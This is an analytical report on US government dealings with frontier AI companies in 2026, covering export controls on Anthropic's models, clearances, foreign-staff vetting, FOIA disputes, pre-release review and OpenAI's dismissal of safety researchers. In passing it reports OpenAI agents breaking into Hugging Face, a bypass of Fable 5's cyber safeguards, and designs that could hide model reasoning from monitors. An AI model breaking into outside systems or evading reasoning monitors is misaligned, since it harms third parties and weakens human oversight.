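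Anthropic had named the Department of Energy as a defendant in its California lawsuit, so Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the department from carrying out the order. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that federal workers who had lost access to Claude for Government learned in early April that they could log in again. Livermore had a different product, Claude for Enterprise, so the report does not show whether its staff ever lost access. It is also unclear whether the NNSA continued to work with Anthropic on the classifier.

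In June, the government separately restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It lifted the restrictions within weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

The ban did not end Anthropic's relationship with the Department of Energy. In October, the White House announced the company's pledge of $150 million, 13 days after the appeals court had upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. The two are legally compatible because the exclusion does not cover the Department of Energy. But the national laboratories also do research for the Pentagon, and the exclusion may apply to that work. A laboratory that gives Claude to all its staff might then have to keep it out of some projects, including the joint one on weapons parts.

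### Published results

| Work | People with access | Classification | Result made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | NNSA staff | Top Secret | The classifier that followed |
| Los Alamos biology study | 10 participants | Openly published | Pilot paper, December 2025 |
| 1,000 Scientist AI Jam | Over 1,000 at nine laboratories | Not stated | No scores in OpenAI's accounts |
| OpenAI on Venado | Researchers at three laboratories | Classified, level not stated | None in the announcements |
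| Claude at Livermore | About 10,000 | Not stated | None in the announcement |
| Genesis Mission | About 2,000 for Codex | Open and classified work | Awards and pledges, few findings so far |

The classifier and the biology paper both concern the risks of AI, and there is much less to examine on scientific discovery, the stated purpose of most of this work. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published on the first anniversary of Genesis, gives totals of 297 projects, 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from its partners. It also describes two projects, on nuclear power and the electric grid, but covers only what they will do. The fact sheet calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but this is the department's new name for AI in general and does not mean that the laboratories have a more powerful kind of system.

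Most of the projects are less than six months old, and research often takes years, so the lack of findings does not yet indicate failure. The nuclear weapons work may never produce much public evidence. Los Alamos credits Venado with advances in materials, disease treatment and the power grid during its first year, but it was then on an open network and did not yet run OpenAI's reasoning models.

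## Cleared staff, foreign employees and staff protest

Only people with a government security clearance may see classified information, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens. Frontier AI companies hire researchers from around the world, so many of their best people can't work on classified networks. For just over two weeks in June 2026, the government also made citizenship a condition of access to two of Anthropic's commercial models. Some employees, of any nationality, object to military work on principle.

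### The facility clearance

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to the federal rule that Jones quotes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company. A newcomer therefore first needs a customer or partner with classified work, which gives an AI company another reason to team up with an established contractor.

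The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency lists the other conditions (DCSA, 2025). The company must have a legitimate need for access, be organised and located in the United States, and have a record of integrity. It needs enough senior managers who are eligible for clearances. It must not be under foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that conflicts with the national interest.

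For the ownership review, the company fills in a form on its foreign interests. Under DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreign dominance over its management could harm its classified work. A company with a foreign shareholder can still be eligible. If the stake is small, a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. A controlling owner may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

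This matters to AI companies because several have raised money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds. Anthropic's investors evidently did not prevent it from getting a Top Secret facility clearance. But negotiating such a plan takes time, and Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* suggests that founders who expect to need a clearance consider limiting foreign investment from the start.

DCSA publishes no typical waiting time for the whole process. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* describes DCSA's roadmap, under which a company must submit its papers between days 10 and 20 and its managers' applications and fingerprints by day 45. These are deadlines for paperwork, and a decision can come much later. Jones reports that DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, so companies cause some of the delay.

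### Background checks and secure rooms

An employee also needs a sponsor, normally an employer that has a facility clearance and a job requiring access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, travel, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then decide whether the person is an acceptable risk.

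A Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average in early 2025, though some people can start work sooner on an interim clearance. A company may have replaced a model by the time an engineer is cleared to support it. People who already hold a clearance are therefore especially valuable to AI companies.

Staff may read classified material only in approved places. For intelligence material, that means a SCIF, a room or building with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. People must leave their phones outside, and an engineer who sees a model fail inside can't send a screenshot to the team that trained it.

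A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see classified information. The person must also need it for their work and must first sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose it. A cleared engineer therefore may not tell an uncleared manager what a military unit asked a model to do, even if the manager has to approve a fix to the model. The engineer can report that the model mishandles long tables, provided this reveals nothing classified.

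Secrecy rules make it harder for a company to enforce its limits on use. A cleared OpenAI researcher who suspected that a unit had broken one of those limits could not simply take the details to the company's lawyers or policy staff. A cleared company must have at least one senior manager with a clearance, and the researcher could tell that manager if the government agreed that the manager needed to know. The researcher could also go to an inspector general.

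### Engineers in military units and former officials in the companies

OpenAI has promised the Pentagon cleared safety researchers as well as cleared forward-deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's organisation. The researchers are to help improve the systems over time, which seems closer to advising on the models than approving each use.

According to the text The Intercept obtained, the February amendment lets the engineers work in "warfighting support settings", which include service and theatre components as well as the combatant commands. Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The clause supports her point that they work closely together, but it only permits the postings, and an engineer at a combatant command might be repairing a logistics tool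 rather than working on such systems.

None of the four companies appears to have published how many of its employees hold security clearances. OpenAI and Anthropic have advertised government engineering jobs that require an active clearance.

The military has also recruited from the companies. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The ceremony took place three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement, but the dates are not evidence of favouritism, because the Pentagon's AI office awarded the agreement, not the Army. A more lasting problem is that an executive who advises the Army on technology may work for a company that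 sells such technology.

Former national security officials have taken board and advisory roles at AI companies. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council, launched in August 2025, includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency.

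Both companies also want counterintelligence specialists to protect them from spies. Most such jobs at AI and chip companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000, well above government salaries. The companies are competing with the government for people it trained, although the government also benefits when the models are better protected.

### The export order of 12 June 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against cyberattacks, three days earlier. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

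The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, citing The New York Times, reports that executives had less than 90 minutes, that managers gave staff several different explanations, and that one employee asked, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

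*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause was a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found it and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, had passed it on to officials. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

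A ban on foreigners does not address a flaw in the safeguards very well, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The order makes more sense as a quick way to take the models offline, which was its practical effect.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

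The licence requirement included deemed exports, so it affected foreign staff in the United States. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

Mayer Brown gives three reasons to doubt that the department's powers reach as far as the order did:

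- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the view that using software remotely is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it went beyond the department's powers.

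These objections are strongest for customers, who only send questions to a model and receive answers. An employee may handle the weights and the source code, and the deemed export rule has long covered source code on the control list. The government therefore probably has firmer authority over a laboratory's foreign staff than over foreign users.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, and selected partner organisations and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, explicitly including those on deemed exports (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government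 standoff*).

The licence requirement therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. It is unclear whether their American colleagues could keep using the models internally during that time.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* overstates the legal position by suggesting that such a rule, applied to every company, might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all because so many foreigners work on them. Companies could apply for licences, but the effect could still be severe because each application for an employee covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

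### The idea of barring foreign staff

The order revived an older worry about foreign employees at US laboratories. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring these employees from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world.

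About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, quoted in Just Security. A ban would affect a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The companies don't publish figures. In another count that Just Security cites, 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

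Insider threats at AI companies are a real problem for officials. A court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes OpenAI training sessions in which staff learn about a friendly parent at a playground who turns out to be a spy. In October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors accused him of hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He is charged with illegal recording, not espionage or theft of trade secrets, and has pleaded not guilty.

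A ban on "foreign persons" would probably not have covered Alfozan. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that he is a lawful permanent resident, and export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens. A ban that included permanent residents would affect many more researchers and still miss any American whom a foreign service had recruited. Neither this broader ban nor limits on access to models would stop people from recording meetings.

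### Vetting according to access

Just Security proposes that companies vet people according to the damage they could do, as the government does with its own staff. A company would write a technology control plan that sets out who may use what and under which conditions. Defence contractors and chipmakers already have such plans.

| Employee's access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
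| Unreleased models, or tests for help with cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Review of travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain countries |
| Power to move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and criteria adapted from the government's clearance rules |

Just Security wants companies to log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Most industries only need to record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any existing file. The logs would deter misuse and give the company a record if it had to report a violation.

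Checks on employees can conflict with California law. If a company hires an outside investigator, it must tell the employee about the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed a week before the order on Anthropic, lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies may help AI companies. With that help, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

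That arrangement would protect sources, but an employee could lose a job without learning why and have no way to correct a mistake. A review of contacts could also indirectly reintroduce nationality as a criterion, because almost anyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with people there. The effect would depend largely on whether reviewers treated weekly calls to a parent differently from dealings with an undeclared business partner.

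Vetting cannot remove every barrier either. The Commerce Department lets companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Separate arms-export rules set a policy of refusing any licence to share military technical data with Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep Chinese employees out of certain work, such as tests that try to make a model produce weapons designs. This restriction is much narrower than a ban on using frontier models and leaves them able to do most of their jobs.

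### Resignations and protest letters

At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in its robotics division, left in early March 2026. She wrote on X that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI had already added its stronger clauses on surveillance by then, but they evidently did not satisfy her.

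Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, had left for Anthropic a few days earlier. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, describes both him and Kalinowski as having resigned over values. In the quoted passages of his announcement, Schwarzer praises Anthropic's values but does not mention the Pentagon. He also wanted to return to hands-on research. He left the day after OpenAI amended the agreement, so a connection is plausible but not established.

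Other employees protested but stayed. When Anthropic sued the government in March, 37 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the court to side with Anthropic, a competitor of both companies. That took some courage, but they were a small group at companies with thousands of staff.

Google's employees have the longest record of protest. Their 2018 petition preceded Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract. TIME reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter that May asking the company to end its military contracts. In April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google still put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks.

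The 2018 protest probably had more influence because Google had little to lose by giving up one small contract. By 2026, the company had dropped its pledge on weapons, and its competitors were already working for the Pentagon. Google would have lost more by refusing, and its refusal might not have kept AI off the classified networks.

### Effects on recruitment

Amodei has claimed that Anthropic's values help it keep staff. At a conference in March 2026, he said it had lost only two employees to Meta during Meta's recruitment drive the previous summer, compared with "several dozen" from OpenAI. Even if his numbers are right, they cover a period months before the break with the Pentagon, so they can't show whether the break affected retention. Anthropic has also lost people over principle, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February, partly because the company had changed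 a safety policy.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in June, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic faces US model ban amid safety warnings*. The report does not link his move to military work. Researchers often change employers, for reasons that include pay, computing power and colleagues.

Public evidence shows that the Pentagon agreement led one senior person to leave OpenAI and may have influenced another. It does not show whether hiring became harder or easier for OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither company has published how many candidates turned down offers, or how many employees left each month before and after February 2026, which one would need to know to establish this.

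There is equally little evidence that the June order drove foreign researchers away. It lasted less than three weeks, and people who depend on a visa or have a family to move can't leave that quickly. Any effect is more likely to appear among students and researchers abroad who are choosing where to work next, because they now know that the US government can cut off a foreign employee's access to a company's best model in one evening.

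## What is kept secret and under which rule

Seven kinds of secrecy affect frontier AI companies. The government imposes most of them, but the companies impose trade secrecy themselves. Who makes information secret, and whether anyone can challenge that decision, depends on the rule.

| Kind of secrecy | Who decides | What they withhold | Who hears a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials with authority from the President | Government information that could damage national security | The agency, then a panel of several agencies |
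| Restricted Data | Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons information, whoever produced it | Department of Energy |
| Contract clauses | The Pentagon's contracting officer | Unclassified information about the work | Nobody outside the contract |
| Freedom of Information Act exemptions | The agency that holds the records | Whole records or parts of them | The agency, then a federal court |
| Secrecy orders | Commissioner for Patents, at a defence agency's request | An invention in a patent application | Secretary of Commerce |
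| Government access before release | Formally the company, at officials' request | The model itself, for a time | Nobody, under the June 2026 order |
| Trade secrecy | The company | Designs, training methods, data and weights | Nobody, unless a law or court requires disclosure |

### Classification and Restricted Data

An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company's private research does not meet this condition, so officials can't classify a commercial model just because it is powerful. Work on classified networks is covered. A model's summary of a Secret report is also Secret, and a detailed record of the model's mistakes probably is too.

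Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law or to avoid embarrassment. Anyone can ask an agency to review whether a document still needs protection, but the person has to know enough about the document to ask for it.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Secrecy makes sense here because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and attackers would learn which techniques worry the government. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is reasonable or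 whether rival companies get equal treatment.

Restricted Data is broader than classified information in one respect, because it can include information the government neither owns nor paid for. The Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the Department of Energy has declassified it. Read literally, the Act would cover a working weapon design as soon as a chatbot derived it from public physics. Courts have hardly tested that reading. In 1979 the government sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

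In one documented case, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators that left out whatever was too secret to share. Someone who wants the rest can ask the Department of Energy to declassify it, but the panel that hears appeals on ordinary classification has no authority over Restricted Data.

### Contract clauses and prepublication review

The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a contract or a related programme without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts some fundamental research and information that is already public.

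The rules that require this clause do not cover other transaction agreements, so each company negotiates its own terms. OpenAI published selected clauses of its February 2026 agreement, so either the Pentagon agreed or the contract did not prohibit it. OpenAI did not provide the full contract when The Intercept asked for it.

Cleared staff with access to intelligence material also personally agree to submit related writing for prepublication review, even after they leave the job. An author can appeal a decision within the agency and then sue, but judges usually defer to the agency on what is classified. If an OpenAI researcher saw a model fail on an intelligence network and later wanted to publish a paper on that kind of failure, the researcher would probably have to submit it for review first, even if it mentioned no operation.

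### Secrecy orders on inventions

Defense agencies screen patent applications. If one concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents issues a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can appeal and claim compensation. In recent years, around 6,000 orders have been in force at any time.

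It is unclear whether any patent secrecy orders cover a frontier AI company's work, because an inventor under an order may not discuss the invention. Secrecy orders are unlikely to affect these companies' most valuable methods. The patent office normally publishes the patents it grants, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret doesn't apply for one.

### The Freedom of Information Act

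The Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. The act does not cover companies, so nobody can use it to get documents directly from OpenAI. Four of its nine exemptions matter most here:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. Courts sometimes disagree about which statutes qualify, as the Department of Justice notes in its list of them.
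- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal advice and legally privileged material.

Under Exemption 4, the Pentagon may be able to withhold more about a company's models if the company itself publishes little about them. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, an agency no longer has to show that releasing information would substantially harm the company's competitive position. It can generally withhold the information because the company keeps it private.

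A judge can order an agency to release records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has restated the rule that an agency must also hand over any part of a document that no exemption covers, unless that part is "inextricably intertwined" with the rest. Judges sometimes reject the government's explanations for withholding records. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) reports that the Pentagon had withheld 5,000 pages from a journalist who asked about its use of AI. The judge found that the department had not adequately explained why an exemption for critical infrastructure applied, but ruled for neither side, so the journalist did not get the pages at that point.

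### The lawsuit over the contract papers

Much of what is publicly known about the four companies' prototype agreements comes from a FOIA lawsuit. The Intercept requested the documents in March 2026, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and sued in April.

The Pentagon released the papers with many redactions. Later versions of the contracts list more items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions. The Intercept reports that the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company could waive its own confidentiality but not the Pentagon's secrecy.

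One redaction is directly relevant to the dispute about "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in the disputed version of OpenAI's contract, under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept, the amendment of 27 February has the same heading, but the government redacted all the text below it.

The hidden text may contain sensitive details, but a judge could read it in private and decide which parts to release. The Justice Department's lawyer has promised the correct version of the earlier document but has not given a definite date.

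### Gaps in the spending records

To file a good FOIA request, a person first has to know that a contract exists. USAspending.gov, the government's main public website on federal spending, does not help much with military AI. According to Poulson, it leaves out agreements known as "other transaction agreements" because they fall outside the normal purchasing rules. Since the omission follows from the type of agreement, no official has to decide to keep a particular one secret, and a citizen has no refusal to appeal.

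A more specialised procurement database did list these agreements. In late February 2026, the government began redirecting the database's visitors to another site that requires an account to see the records. Poulson found that the records could still be retrieved in March through an automated connection to the old data, but anonymous searches had become harder. Poulson says OpenAI's Cyber Command contract went almost unnoticed partly because of the rules on publishing these agreements.

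The remaining records are not fully reliable either. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, inserted two false $1 subcontracts to OpenAI to demonstrate a weakness in the system. He reported the weakness to an inspector general in mid-2025, but the false entries were still there when Poulson wrote about them. The inspector general's office did not answer Poulson's questions, so it is hard to tell how common such entries are.

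### Early government access and GPT-5.6

The June 2026 order also affects when companies release their models. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a company can:

- ask whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

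The 30 days come before the company gives the model to those partners, so the general public may wait longer. News reports often describe them less precisely as a period before release. Officials must protect what the company shows them, including through nondisclosure terms. The order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing, but it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company may refuse a request, but the order provides no way to appeal against one.

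OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an improvised version of this process before the framework existed. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

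On 26 June, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 for around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration then approved a wide release, which took place on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

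OpenAI complied with the government's request but wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. On the same day, OpenAI published test scores and a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The request therefore delayed access to the model much more than information about it, though most outsiders couldn't check that information until July.

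The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the episode as de facto government approval for public releases. Altman's account supports this view, since he wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plan at the government's request. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export order to take Anthropic's best models off the market, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree even though the process was officially voluntary.

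Forlini (2026) reports that Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive".

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework for testing AI models around the beginning of August and told a few companies at a meeting that it would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that companies not at the meeting might not take part because they know too little about the process. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

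The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank. He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works. The distinction is useful because a company could cheat on a test if it knew the questions, but knowing how long the review takes or who approves the trusted partners wouldn't help it cheat.

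The nonprofit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August and asked for a quick response. On 1 September it sued to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Images of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that nearly everything of substance was redacted.

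On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 main records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did supply an index with a reason for each refusal, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

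| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government has stronger reasons for withholding some of these records than others. It says the names of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which Exemption 4 is meant to protect. The earliest of these messages is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, so it may concern that model.

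Two of the three exemptions look weak for the framework itself. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials receive before a decision, and an official had reportedly described the framework as complete by 1 August. Under Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government. The government appears to have written the framework, however.

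Exemption 1 is the government's best argument, because judges rarely overrule officials on whether a disclosure would damage national security. Officials still have to justify withholding all seven pages, including any that only explain how a company applies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

The administration has also stopped publishing information that used to be public. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop issuing its public assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. Such an instruction requires much less than classification does, because nobody has to identify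 the damage that publication would cause.

### Trade secrecy and the OpenAI dismissals

A company can keep its own work secret without any official's permission. The law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the company takes reasonable steps to guard it. Those steps usually include confidentiality agreements, restricted access and the threat of dismissal. Federal law makes an exception for an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, which excludes safety concerns about something legal.

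In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into leaks about the internal designs of its models. Those designs matter for safety as well as for competition, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff read these steps to see what a model is doing. OpenAI used them, for example, to investigate how hundreds of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three researchers worried about new designs that could let models reason for longer while writing down less.

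On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this sort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". The company then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. It dismissed them a week later.

OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, repeated access to an executive's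 email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. The effect of the dismissals on other staff may matter more. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but dismissing three people over contact with third parties would plausibly make others more careful.

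### Limits on outside evaluators

Independent evaluators could tell the public whether a model is safe without revealing how it works, but they need the company's permission to examine it. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems. Anthropic excludes some information, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to assess its safety systems, but METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

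METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident caused similar friction. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, and Korbak worried that METR would see too little. Both concerns are reasonable. Without knowing a model's architecture, an evaluator can measure what the model does but will find it harder to judge whether people could still monitor the next design.

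Unlike a FOIA requester, METR can't go to court if a company withholds something. It can refuse to take part or say publicly that its access was limited. These are weak options for a small organisation that needs the company's cooperation for its next evaluation.

### Has defence work made the companies less open?

OpenAI was already withholding basic facts about its models before it allowed military work. Its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware and computing power used, how the training data was built, and how the model was trained. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Its ban on military use lasted another ten months, so defense contracts are very unlikely to explain the omissions.

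In April 2025, two months after Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, with six-month delays for strategically important papers on generative AI. But the reported aim was to protect Google's commercial lead. Published accounts of OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 don't connect them with the Pentagon either.

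It is less clear whether defense work explains OpenAI's internal security. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a July 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks, cut computers off from the internet and limited which employees could discuss new products and algorithms. The report appeared about a month after OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Wilkins suggests that federal security demands might be a reason, but also mentions Chinese competitors and Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff. OpenAI said that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Its secrets are so valuable that it would probably have tightened security even without a military customer.

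The strongest evidence that defence work increases secrecy concerns the defence work itself. The Pentagon has redacted the contracts, and much of what its staff learn about the models on classified networks will stay there. Most of this information would not exist if the companies had refused military customers, so keeping it secret does not make their existing research less open.

CAISI's assessments are different because the public used to receive them and no longer does. The reason was clearly national security, specifically concern about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The government would have had that concern even if none of the companies had sold anything to the Pentagon. It therefore makes sense to separate the effect of defence contracts from that of the government's wider interest in powerful models, which has so far taken more information away from the public.

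Defense work may also suppress research in ways that are hard to detect. If engineers with security clearances discover a flaw they can't write about, nobody outside will know that a paper is missing. Comparing what each company published on each subject before and after its first military contract might reveal a gap, but it would be difficult to tell how much of it was due to secrecy rules rather than competition.

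### The Pentagon's interest in open-weight models

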